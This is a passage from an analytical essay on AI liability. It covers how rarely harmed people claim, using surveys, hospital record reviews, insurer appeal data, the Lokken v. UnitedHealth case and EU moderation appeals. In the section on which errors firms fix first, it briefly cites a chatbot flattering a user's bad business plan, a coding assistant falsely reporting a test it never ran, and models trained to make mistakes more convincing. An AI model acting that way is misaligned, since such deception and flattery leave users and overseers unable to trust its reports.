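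That is still about 5% below the best level when consumers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful services are counted. This comparison leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers. Adding competitors doesn't always improve safety, because each new rival reduces the other agencies' sales and profits, and therefore their return on preventing accidents.

The developer's safety work improves the chatbot for every agency at once, but the developer may not be paid enough to do it. Suppose an improvement costs the developer $100,000 and saves each of five agencies $30,000. The improvement is worth making because it saves $150,000 in total. But the developer has to spend the money before it negotiates, and if it can then bargain for only half of each agency's saving, it would get back only $75,000, so it doesn't make the improvement. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the developer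 more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

Making the developer liable does not necessarily solve this. Tsoy finds that if the law moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover the cost, and everyone invests as before. Adding new liability to the old makes accidents more expensive, which encourages investment, but it also makes the AI less profitable to use, which discourages investment. The second effect can be larger if safety training can do little to reduce most of the cost.

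This seems to contradict De Chiara and colleagues, in whose model accuracy depends on who is liable. The main difference is that Tsoy's agencies know how much the developer has invested when they negotiate, while the expert in the other model has to guess. Because the agencies know this, a safer AI system earns a higher fee even if the developer never pays for an accident. Real deployers probably include both kinds of buyer. A bank that tries an AI system on thousands of its own cases before signing a contract resembles Tsoy's agencies, while a lawyer with a monthly subscription is closer to the expert.

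Some developers take on liability voluntarily. De Chiara and colleagues point to Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output, and suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to investing more. But dividing liability between firms does not make injured people more likely to claim, so if customers recover 5.5% of their losses, the contract only determines which firm pays that 5.5%.

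### Market pressure as a substitute for claims

Tsoy's agencies also care about accidents because accidents damage their reputations. If the fear of losing customers were strong enough, the shortage of claims would have little effect on reliability.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) make the best-known argument of this kind in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, concluding that liability to customers is often not worth its cost. Firms whose products hurt people lose sales, and many products must also meet safety regulations, so liability may add little safety. It is also expensive, with legal expenses averaging more than a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim. They consider the case for liability weakest for widely sold products such as cars and drugs, because consumers and regulators both notice problems with them. Their argument does not depend on juries making mistakes or awarding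 too much.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this evidence is surprisingly scant. They say that much of it consists of anecdotes about products whose sales fell after injuries, and of inconclusive studies comparing strict liability with negligence. They doubt that any body of law could survive if it had to prove its value in this way. They also object that Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators without explaining why, and never mention the principle that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold the manufacturer accountable.

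That principle could justify liability even if liability prevented no accidents, so it does not settle how much firms will spend on reliability. By Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning, market pressure has a limited role in making AI reliable. They say that consumers who believe a product is risky avoid it or pay less for it. A popular chatbot gets plenty of attention, but mostly for errors that someone has noticed, and most of the refund customers have no complaint to share with other shoppers. Regulation does not clearly make up for weak market pressure, since Ramakrishnan describes the rules that developers must meet before releasing a model as "anemic".

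Polinsky and Shavell also distinguish customers from strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill. Strangers cannot punish a firm by buying less from it, so the case for liability is stronger. Many people affected by AI errors are strangers in this sense. If an employer's screening software wrongly rejects a good applicant, she is not the software company's customer, and the employer may remain satisfied with the product.

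Concern for reputation can even discourage investment in accuracy. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a doctor with a lot of reputation to lose will follow an AI's recommendation only if the AI is very accurate. If he knows that the developer would not find that accuracy profitable, he does not use the AI, and the developer has no reason to improve it.

Market pressure also depends partly on lawsuits. Ramakrishnan cites several empirical studies in which the reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than the money they lost. Claimants' lawyers find and publicise internal documents, which has helped to start car recalls. A low claim rate therefore weakens market pressure as well as liability, though perhaps less, because one well-documented lawsuit can inform millions of customers even though it compensates only the person who brought it.

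### Which errors firms fix first

A firm that wants fewer claims will start with the errors that lead to claims. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991): a stronger reward for measured work can make unmeasured work worse. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they have a reason to concentrate on what the test covers and neglect pupils' curiosity.

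An AI firm's measured work is preventing errors that people notice, such as a wrong price or a citation to a nonexistent court case. Flattery is much harder to notice. A user whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may be delighted, and if the business fails, he will probably blame the market or himself. Deception is even harder to notice, as when a coding assistant reports running a test it never ran. Much alignment work aims at these less noticeable errors, so it may attract less money than accuracy work that removes obvious mistakes.

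How serious this is depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. In an extension of Tsoy's model, a firm invests separately in several safety properties and funds each according to what failures of that kind cost the firm. The earlier chatbot has an obvious fault and an equally harmful hidden one, for which customers recover 50% and 2% of their losses respectively. At the same learning rate as before, the firm spends about 12 times as much on the obvious fault as on the hidden one, but raising damages for the obvious fault would not reduce spending on the hidden one.

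Holmström and Milgrom's more worrying result holds only if the tasks draw on the same limited resource. That seems likely in the short run, when a developer has a fixed number of experienced researchers and fixed computing power, but over several years it could hire more people and buy more computers.

The two kinds of work can also conflict directly. A developer can reduce complaints by making its model right more often or by making its mistakes more convincing. Training the model to avoid answers that users complain about rewards both. More liability for the errors users notice could then lead to more errors they miss.

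In the school example, one remedy is to pay teachers a fixed salary and drop the reward for test scores. The equivalent for AI would be to reduce liability for obvious errors, which seems unwise because those errors do real harm and firms know how to prevent many of them. Measuring the hidden errors looks more promising. A regulator or independent tester could give a chatbot bad business plans and count how often it praises them.

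### Whether liability discourages firms from looking for faults

Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives developers a reason not to look for hidden faults in their models. Test results can help a claimant prove that the model caused an injury. They can also show that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. He notes that makers of toxic substances faced similar incentives, but he considers the problem more troubling for AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

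Rare claims make this problem worse. Suppose a fault causes $10 million of harm, of which victims recover 5%, or $500,000. The developer could spend $300,000 to investigate the fault and remove 80% of the harm, which would cut the claims to $100,000 and save it $100,000 overall. But if its test reports lead courts to triple the damages for the remaining harm, it would pay $300,000 in claims and $600,000 in total, so it would do better not to investigate. If victims recovered all their losses, the developer would investigate even with tripled damages, because it would pay $6.3 million instead of $10 million.

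The main argument on the other side, which the example leaves out, is that investigating and repairing the fault may count as reasonable care under negligence. The developer's total cost would then be the $300,000 it spent on that work, less than the $500,000 it would pay if it carelessly did nothing.

Developers do use their testing in this way. When the family of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before releasing it, including for effects on users' mental health. In each case Ramakrishnan found, the developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions. None argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

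These replies show that test records are valuable to a defendant, but they come from firms that had already been sued, and they don't show which tests the firms chose not to run. A developer could test thoroughly where it expects to do well and avoid the subjects where it expects trouble. It is uncertain how much liability has discouraged AI developers from investigating their systems. Ramakrishnan also accepts that market pressure creates much of the same incentive to avoid testing, since bad results can drive customers away. Abolishing liability would therefore not remove that incentive.

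He does not think strict liability would either. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger would still tend to increase awards, and the developer would have an even stronger reason to avoid evidence that its model caused the harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that the attacker used that model. Under negligence, a court can at least ask whether publishing it was reasonable.

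California and New York now require large developers to adopt and disclose safety protocols, but these laws concern catastrophic risks, not flattery or wrong answers about refunds. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also impose extra damages on a developer that failed to look for or disclose the harm it caused. Those damages would apply only after a victim had successfully sued, so they would be much less effective where few people claim. He doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants laws that require developers to investigate risks in advance and that give independent parties the power to check that they do.

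## Surveys and file reviews: how many harmed people make a claim

The last two sections treated the liability share *p* as known. Nobody can observe it directly, but researchers have measured how many harmed people seek redress, which strongly affects *p*. Some researchers survey the public about recent injuries and purchases. Others search records for people who suffered a wrongful injury and then check which of them made a claim. Most of this work concerns hospitals, accidents and ordinary shopping, though a few recent surveys cover AI.

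### Serious injuries and illnesses

The most detailed recent American figures come from the research institute RAND, which repeated a survey that the legal scholar Deborah Hensler had led there thirty years earlier. The torts scholar Ellen Bublick reviews the new survey in the online journal Jotwell. In February 2018, RAND asked 17,161 adults whether they had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017, such as one that kept them off work for four days or in hospital overnight. It found 2,967 who had, asked them for details that May, and questioned them again in August 2020 because claims can take years.

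These people held someone else at least partly responsible for 26% of their injuries and illnesses. They sought compensation for about 7% and filed a lawsuit over 2.4%. (The published figures vary a little. Bublick gives 2.1% for lawsuits, and RAND's figures for how often blame led to a request for compensation run from 27% to 33%.)

The 2.4% includes illnesses and accidents that were nobody's fault, so it is not the share of wrongs that end in a lawsuit. Where people blamed someone, about 9% of cases led to a lawsuit. This is still only a rough guide, because people sometimes blame someone who did nothing wrong or fail to blame someone who did.

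The original survey covered only accidents, but its results were similar. *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991) found that 19% of injured people considered a liability claim. According to *But aren't people running to court all the time*, a page by the American advocacy group Center for Justice & Democracy, RAND found that 10% made some kind of claim, including informal demands and insurance claims, and 2% sued.

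People in the newer survey were much more likely to blame someone when there was an obvious candidate. They blamed someone for 65% of injuries involving motor vehicles, 59% of those involving products and just over half of those involving work or medical treatment. How serious they considered their condition made no difference to whether they blamed anyone, but it made a large difference to whether those who did went on to seek compensation. Among people who blamed someone, 93% of those with an extremely serious condition sought compensation, compared with 26% to 40% of those with less serious ones.

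A firm can therefore pay for much more of the harm than the number of claimants suggests. Suppose 100 people blame a firm for their losses, and 95 of them lost $1,000 each while five lost $100,000 each. If 30% of the first group and 93% of the second recover their losses in full, only a third of the victims collect anything, but the firm pays for 83% of the harm. This doesn't happen with the refund chatbot, because everyone loses $40. It also doesn't happen when a serious harm has a hidden cause, such as software that helped to deny a patient's treatment, because people with severe losses are more likely to claim only once they have found someone to blame.

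Those who blamed someone but asked for nothing often said that claiming did not seem right, or that they had already got the help they needed elsewhere. Others doubted that it was worth the effort or that anyone could prove the cause. Beliefs about fault discouraged claims even for workers' compensation, which pays regardless of fault. Only 29% of people who were injured or fell ill at work applied for it, and the most common reason for not applying was that it "wasn't anyone's fault". Some of these people may only have caught a colleague's cold, which the scheme would not normally cover, but their answer suggests that strict liability for AI may not bring in many more claims unless people know they don't have to prove fault.

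Lawyers turn away many of the harmed people who do contact them. In the newer survey, 53% of those who contacted a lawyer said at least one had rejected them, up from 22% in the original survey. The usual reasons were the cost of proving the case and the small amount at stake. Some of those rejected later found another lawyer.

Lawyers give much the same account. Shepherd (2014) surveyed American lawyers who handle medical malpractice cases, typically for a share of the winnings. Over 75% reported rejecting more than 90% of the cases they screened, and most would not consider a case below a certain value. Many of the rejected cases were probably weak, and these lawyers have a professional interest in arguing for larger awards. But a minimum value would exclude nearly all claims over small AI errors, however clear the proof.

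The RAND researchers conclude that too few injuries lead to lawsuits for them to replace safety regulation. Bublick agrees, but reads the results more optimistically. She points out that 2% of tens of millions of serious harms is still a lot of lawsuits, and that they concentrate on severe injuries in settings where the same kind of harm keeps happening. She suggests asking the firms that are sued repeatedly how much they spend on avoiding it, which can't be learned from surveys of victims.

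### Hospital records checked for negligence

To find out how often wrongful harm leads to a claim, researchers need to identify it without relying on the victims. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) did this as part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which drew a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984. Reviewers read the medical records to find injuries caused by treatment and judged which were due to negligence. The researchers then matched the patients' names against a statewide record of malpractice claims.

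The reviewers found 280 patients with negligent injuries, of whom eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated the claim rate at 1.53%. Because the estimate rests on only eight claims, the margin of error runs from zero to 3.2%, but even at the top of that range, about 97% of negligently injured patients never filed a claim.

The same study contains a figure that seems to contradict this. Localio and colleagues estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims across New York, or one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. The claim rate among negligently injured patients was lower than the 13% this ratio suggests, because most claims came from other patients. The sample contained 51 claims, and the reviewers had found a negligent injury in only eight of the patients involved.

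The other claims may still have had merit. A medical record may omit the mistake the patient complains about, and reviewers can misjudge what they read. Some of the claims probably ended without payment. The data are also more than forty years old. Still, the study shows that the number of claims a defendant faces can be a poor measure of how much it pays for its own carelessness.

### What mismatched claims do to the incentive

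A hospital's financial reason to be careful is the money that care would save it, not the total it pays to claimants. Suppose each negligent injury costs a patient $100,000 and every claim succeeds in full. At New York's rates, there are about 13 claims for every 100 negligent injuries, so the hospital pays $1.3 million, or 13% of what the injuries cost patients. Preventing all 100 injuries would save it only the $153,000 that goes to negligently injured patients. It would still pay more than $1.1 million on the other claims.

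Claims of this sort act like a tax on treating patients. They may lead a hospital to give up a risky specialty, but the hospital doesn't save money on them by making fewer mistakes. But if many of them follow bad outcomes that better treatment would have prevented, even though a reviewer would not call the treatment negligent, the hospital saves money by improving. The claims then work somewhat like strict liability.

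Mismatched claims also make a damages multiplier hard to set. A court that knew only the statewide totals would multiply damages by 7.6. Because only 1.53% of negligently injured patients claim, a careless hospital would then pay for just 12% of the harm it did. A multiplier of 65, which is 1/*p* for these patients, would correct that. But if courts could not identify the mismatched claims and applied the multiplier to every claim, New York's hospitals would pay more than eight times the harm their negligence caused. A large multiplier is therefore safer when courts are better at rejecting mismatched claims.

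AI firms will face mismatched claims too. Some customers will complain that the refund chatbot misled them when it correctly told them they were too late. If the retailer gives $40 to anyone who keeps complaining, its refund bill will depend more on how persistent its customers are than on how accurate the chatbot is. Paying only customers whose transcripts contain a wrong answer would tie the bill to accuracy again, and a transcript is easier to check than medical treatment.

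### Everyday consumer problems

People are far more willing to complain to a shop than to sue a hospital. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025), carried out for the CMA, estimated that UK consumers had 295 million problems with goods and services in a year, counting any problem that caused stress or a loss of money or time. Consumers took some action over 78% of these problems.

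The survey also counted posting a review or asking a friend for help as acting on a problem, so acting did not always mean making a claim. When consumers acted, they contacted the seller in 75% of cases (about 59% of all problems), used an ombudsman or another dispute service in 5%, and took legal action in 1%.

When consumers asked for a full or partial refund, sellers paid in 83% of cases. Overall, 52% of problems ended with the consumer getting at least what they had asked for, or getting something without asking. In 19%, the consumer asked but received nothing or less than they wanted, and in the other 28% they neither asked for nor received anything. These figures leave out cases that involved only an apology or an explanation. Sellers took some action in 42% of the cases where the consumer had done nothing, presumably because they had noticed the problem themselves.

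If AI errors resembled these problems, the shortage of claims would be much less severe than the hospital study suggests. A refund is also quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. But the survey found that consumers did less well when the product cost more.

| Price of the product | Consumer got a good outcome | Neither asked nor received | Asked and got less or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £100 | 58% | 26% | 15% |
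| £101 to £500 | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| £501 to £1,000 | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| £1,001 to £5,000 | 46% | 29% | 25% |
| Over £5,000 | 23% | 35% | 42% |

The median loss per problem was £32, after subtracting any compensation and adding the value of the consumer's time. The total was £71.2 billion, or an average of about £241 per problem, so a minority of expensive problems accounts for most of the uncompensated loss. Judging by price, which is only a rough guide to the size of the loss, sellers seem to resist claims about those problems most. That resistance offsets some of the increase in *p* that comes from badly harmed people claiming more often.

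The survey's category for misleading information is close to the refund chatbot's error. Consumers who reported this problem acted in 83% of cases, but only 37% of the problems ended well, compared with 54% of problems that did not involve misleading information. One likely reason is that a customer can show a shop a broken kettle more easily than she can prove what a salesperson told her. A chatbot's written record should help if the customer has kept a copy or the retailer is willing to look for its own.

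The most common reasons consumers gave for doing nothing were that the problem was not serious enough (27%) and that they expected to fail (21%). Some found the process too slow, too complicated or unclear. The median product price was £30 when the problem seemed too minor and £189 when the consumer expected to fail, so people gave up on some fairly large losses because they thought the seller would refuse.

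Firms have some influence over whether people act on a problem. Consumers acted on 91% of problems with purchases from websites where private individuals sell to each other, such as eBay, but on only 48% of those with purchases through social media, although the second figure rests on 73 cases. eBay has a standard complaints procedure, which a seller on social media may not offer. A retailer could lower its liability share without preventing any harm by making its chatbot the only way to complain about the chatbot.

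Addario and colleagues also found that people under 40 and people in financial difficulty were more likely than others to have problems and less likely to act on them. Firms that mainly serve these customers would have less incentive to prevent errors than firms with older, better-off customers.

People do not always make a claim, even when a product is physically dangerous. OPSS (2025), a report for the UK's product safety regulator, surveyed 10,037 adults, of whom 2,468 had experienced a safety problem with a product. The most common response, at 39%, was to throw the product away or stop using it. Only 15% returned it for a refund or exchange, and 14% complained to the seller. Throwing away a faulty charger protects its owner, but the seller keeps her money and may never learn of the fault. People who give up on an unreliable chatbot similarly stop using it, but they may also cancel a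 subscription, which costs the firm revenue.

### Going to court

Surveys in England and Wales give broader evidence on the use of courts than those in the United States, because they cover disputes of all kinds. Ames, Gallop and colleagues (2024) interviewed 10,324 adults for the *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023*. Half had faced a problem in the previous 18 months that the law might have resolved, such as a faulty purchase, a debt or a dispute with a landlord. Of that half, 12% used a formal process, which includes an ombudsman and mediation as well as the courts. Only 5% were involved in a court or tribunal case, and for about two in five of them, the other side had started it.

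Three-quarters of people said that they would not have described their problem as legal when it began, and for consumer problems the figure was 82%. Of those who did see their problem as legal, 27% used a formal process, compared with 20% of those who called their problem very serious and 12% of people overall. Consumer problems were the most likely to end with self-help alone, such as searching online or talking to the other side.

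Most people with a problem never considered court. The most common reasons were that they had no need to (35%) and that the matter was too trivial (28%), while 9% did not know it was possible. Another 14% of people with a problem considered court and decided against it, mainly because of the cost of a lawyer (29%), the stress (28%) and court fees (25%).

Small-claims procedures are meant to remove some of these obstacles. They let people bring modest claims under simpler rules and usually without a lawyer, so some of those who worried about legal costs may have been deterred by an expense they could have avoided. Claimants still face stress and fees, and 37% of people who paid a court or tribunal fee themselves had to borrow at least some of the money. A claimant who wins may still have to enforce the order to pay if the firm ignores it, which is a much more serious worry with an AI start-up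 that has run out of money than with a large retailer.

When losses are too small to take to court, the share the firm pays depends almost entirely on how it handles direct complaints and on whatever regulators and class actions add.

### Harm from AI

Some surveys now cover AI directly, but their results depend heavily on what they count as harm. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, commissioned a survey of 4,000 internet users in January 2025. *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (DRCF, 2025) reports that, among people who had used generative AI, 17% had noticed inaccurate information, 18% missing information and 9% something the AI had invented, such as a source.

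Among users who had noticed any problem, 11% said that it had harmed them or someone else. Of the 2,037 users, 1,433 answered this question, so roughly 8% of all users reported harm. (The report's text gives 70% as the share who noticed no problem, but the number who answered implies that about 70% did notice one.) The harms included falling for scams, making mistakes at work because of wrong information, and, for some students, being caught by their universities using AI in essays when it was not allowed. No court would make a developer pay for that last kind of harm.

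The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) announced a survey of 3,513 UK residents. Two-thirds of them reported experiencing harms such as false information, financial fraud and deepfakes, according to ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025), a summary by a translators' association. This figure is much higher than 8% probably because of what each survey led people to count as harm, and has little to do with how dangerous AI is. Someone who sees a deepfake of a politician and isn't fooled may report it as a harm in this survey, but probably wouldn't in one that gives financial loss and serious mistakes at work as examples. A claim rate calculated from the higher figure would be very low, mostly because few of those people lost anything that a firm could repay.

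In the DRCF survey, only 22% of people were confident that they could seek compensation if something went wrong, and 44% were not. Confidence was higher among users of generative AI (33%) than among non-users (10%). These figures measure expectations, not how many harmed people claimed. But expecting to fail was the second most common reason for not acting among British consumers generally, so this pessimism is likely to keep some people with good claims from making them.

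### Harm that nobody notices

All these surveys depend on people knowing that something went wrong. Careful wording can get people to mention disputes even if they have never thought of the law. Ames and colleagues, for instance, asked about "everyday problems" and avoided the word "legal". But no wording can get people to report harm that nobody perceives, a problem that Fitzgerald and Dickins pointed out.

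AI widens this gap. The DRCF's researchers found that 40% of people had used generative AI without realising it, often by reading a summary at the top of their search results, while 35% had used it knowingly. Someone who unknowingly acts on a wrong answer from AI may discover the loss and still not connect it with AI. The researchers also warn that users may often fail to notice inaccurate or missing information, so the 17% and 18% who reported these problems are likely to be underestimates.

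The consumer survey allows a rough estimate of how much discovering an error affects the claim rate. Suppose customers who discover the refund error contact the retailer 59% of the time, the rate at which British consumers contact sellers about other problems. If half of affected customers discover the error, 29% of them all will ask for redress. If only 7% discover it, 4% will, the same as in the refund example. On these figures, the claim rate is so low because few customers discover the error, so telling them about it would raise the rate much more than a simpler complaint form, which would have little effect.

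A retailer could use the Harvard study's method to find out how many customers misinformed by its chatbot never complain. Employees would compare the answers in a random sample of conversations with the actual returns policy, then look up which of the misinformed customers had complained. This would be far cheaper than reviewing 30,000 medical records. But the retailer would then have a list of customers it owes money, so a regulator with access to the conversations may have to do the review instead.

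## Appeal records: how often automated and insurer decisions are challenged

Surveys depend on people remembering and reporting a problem, whereas health insurers and online platforms record each decision they make against someone and each appeal they receive. These records miss people who never got a formal decision. Everyone in them could have known that a decision had gone against them, though not necessarily that it was wrong, so the records give some idea of how many people claim when noticing the problem is not the main obstacle.

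### Denials by American health insurers

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require patients to get approval before receiving expensive care, such as a stay in a nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests for approval in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

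Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the federal data do not separate denials that involved software from the rest.

| Type of insurance | Denials | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, approval before care, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, six large insurers, 2025 | Not published | Not published | 67% |
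| Traditional Medicare, approval before care, 2022 | 72,000 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Marketplace plans, bills after care, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% |

The 67% comes from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), in which KFF collected figures that insurers had to publish for the first time this year. It does not necessarily mean that appeals became less successful, because it covers only non-urgent requests and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members, not its number of appeals. This weighting gives more influence to an insurer like Kaiser Permanente, which reversed only 40% of appealed denials in 2025 and whose members appealed just 1.6% of denials in 2024.

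KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy individually through the government website HealthCare.gov. Fewer than 1% of denials led to an appeal, and insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials. These denials concern bills for care the patient has already had. Insurers cited administrative reasons, such as paperwork problems, for 25% of denials and a lack of medical necessity for only 5%. They paid some of the bills later, after the clinic filed a new claim.

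Few people who lose an appeal take it further. Members of marketplace plans took about 4% of their failed appeals to an outside reviewer. Many may not know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

### How many wrong denials appeals correct

An insurer's incentive to decide accurately depends on how many of its wrong denials it ends up paying for. The Medicare Advantage figures imply about 472,000 appeals in 2024, of which about 381,000 succeeded. The other 3.6 million denials were not appealed, and the federal data don't show how many of those were wrong. Assuming every successful appeal corrected a wrong denial, the table shows how the share of wrong denials that insurers end up paying for varies with that number.

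| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All wrong denials | Share that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7% (same as appealed denials) | 3.3 million | 11.5% |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 17% |
| 20% | 1.1 million | 34% |
| 5% | 0.6 million | 68% |

Patients who appeal are not a random sample of those whose requests an insurer denies. Patients are more likely to appeal if their doctor thinks the insurer made an obvious mistake and offers to write a letter, and more likely to give up if their plan clearly excludes what they asked for. Unappealed denials are therefore probably wrong less often than appealed ones, which makes 11.5% look too low. But some people with excellent cases don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know how, and this pushes the estimate back down.

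The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet more than eight in ten appeals succeeded every year. If people had already been appealing nearly all the wrong denials in 2019, the additional appeals should have failed much more often. Appeals would therefore probably overturn many of the denials that people still accept. This evidence is only suggestive, because the kinds of care that insurers denied may also have changed.

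Comparisons between types of care are less helpful. In traditional Medicare, patients and suppliers appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for non-urgent ambulance journeys and won 26.3%. This would fit with people appealing their strongest cases first, but Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest success rate among large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024.

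A successful appeal does not prove that the insurer made a mistake either. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. If that explains half of the successful appeals, and 20% of unappealed denials were wrong, appeals corrected about 21% of wrong denials instead of 34%. Insurers may also have other reasons to reverse a denial. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this leads insurers to review first appeals more carefully, which could help explain why they reverse more denials than insurers in other programmes.

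The range matters less for marketplace plans because so few people appeal. Even if only 1% of the unappealed denials were wrong, appeals would have corrected less than a tenth of all wrong denials, not counting bills that clinics successfully resubmitted.

A review like the Harvard study, applied to a random sample of unappealed denials, would narrow these ranges. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, published an audit in November 2026 that did not include such a review. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the audit found minor problems in how the company develops its medical policies but did not examine how the company applies them.

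### Why losing an appeal is a weak penalty

An insurer that loses an appeal usually has to pay only for the care it should have approved. If it wrongly denies 1,000 requests for care costing $10,000 each, and appeals correct a third of them, it pays about $3.3 million and keeps the other $6.7 million, minus the cost of handling the appeals. Even if every patient appealed and won, the insurer would spend only the cost of handling the appeals more than if it had approved every request.

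For damages alone to remove the gain, the insurer would have to pay about three times the cost of care in each successful appeal, or nearly nine times if appeals correct only 11.5% of wrong denials. These multipliers assume that people appeal denials of cheap and expensive care equally often. They also leave out the harm to patients whose treatment is delayed or never happens, which can far exceed the price of the care.

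An insurer that expects few appeals has less financial reason to make its review software more accurate, particularly if the errors tend to save it money. It still has other reasons to avoid wrong denials, since a patient who is denied rehabilitation may return to hospital at the insurer's expense, and members can change plans.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

A lawsuit in Minnesota accuses UnitedHealth of exploiting this. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, and more patients have since joined.

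The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million patients, and predicts how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment. It also alleges that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not.

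The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and used it anyway because only about 0.2% of patients would appeal. They say the company expected patients to be too ill, poorly informed or short of money to challenge a denial. They also say that staff refused to release the tool's reports, calling them proprietary, and that the company asked patients who won for new medical records so it could restart the process.

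The 90% is the share of *appealed* denials that the plaintiffs believe insurers or judges reversed, so the selection problem applies to it in full. They state it "upon information and belief", meaning they had not yet proved it. The 0.2% comes from KFF's data on marketplace plans in 2021, not from UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage patients. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, the appeal rate was 11.5%, more than fifty times as high. If wrong denials are appealed at the average rate and every appeal succeeds, an insurer pays for one in 500 wrongly denied claims at 0.2% and about one in nine at 11.5%. The strategy the plaintiffs describe would be less profitable at the higher rate but could still be profitable.

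UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the group that includes naviHealth, said in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that qualified physicians make these decisions. The company describes nH Predict as a guide that helps patients, carers and clinicians plan a recovery. A Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This does not establish that the additional denials were wrong, or that the tool caused them.

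No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025, a judge let some of the claims go ahead, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Federal Medicare law displaced several of the others. The case is now mainly a contract dispute. The plaintiffs argue that the plan documents promised decisions by clinicians, as Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its documents about nH Predict and the names of staff involved in denials for 300 patients, but not the tool's source code.

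The plaintiffs have since proposed a way to calculate damages that does not depend on appeals. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that patients overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the claims review they had paid for. If this argument succeeds for a whole class, UnitedHealth would have to compensate patients who never challenged a denial, and its liability share could be much higher than its appeal rate. The company wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages over prices that a regulator has approved.

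On 1 September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add that defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). It also asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, the plaintiffs had until 31 December to ask for a class action and the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but those dates may now be later.

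### Moderation decisions on online platforms

Software's role is better documented in online moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content, and lets users complain to the platform for free. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contains about 3.8 billion such decisions from the last six months, and 43% of them were fully automated. Most of the users affected lose a post or an account rather than money, but they too must choose whether to accept the decision or challenge it.

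Users challenged 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, collected 630 million decisions that eight large social media platforms made in the second half of 2025. In the same months, the social media platforms listed in Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* decided about 38 million complaints, according to their official reports. That implies a claim rate of roughly six complaints for every 100 decisions.

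The rate is approximate. Trujillo and colleagues found gaps and delays in the data, including 56 days when X submitted almost nothing. Some complaints also come from people who reported a post that the platform left up, so they don't challenge a removal.

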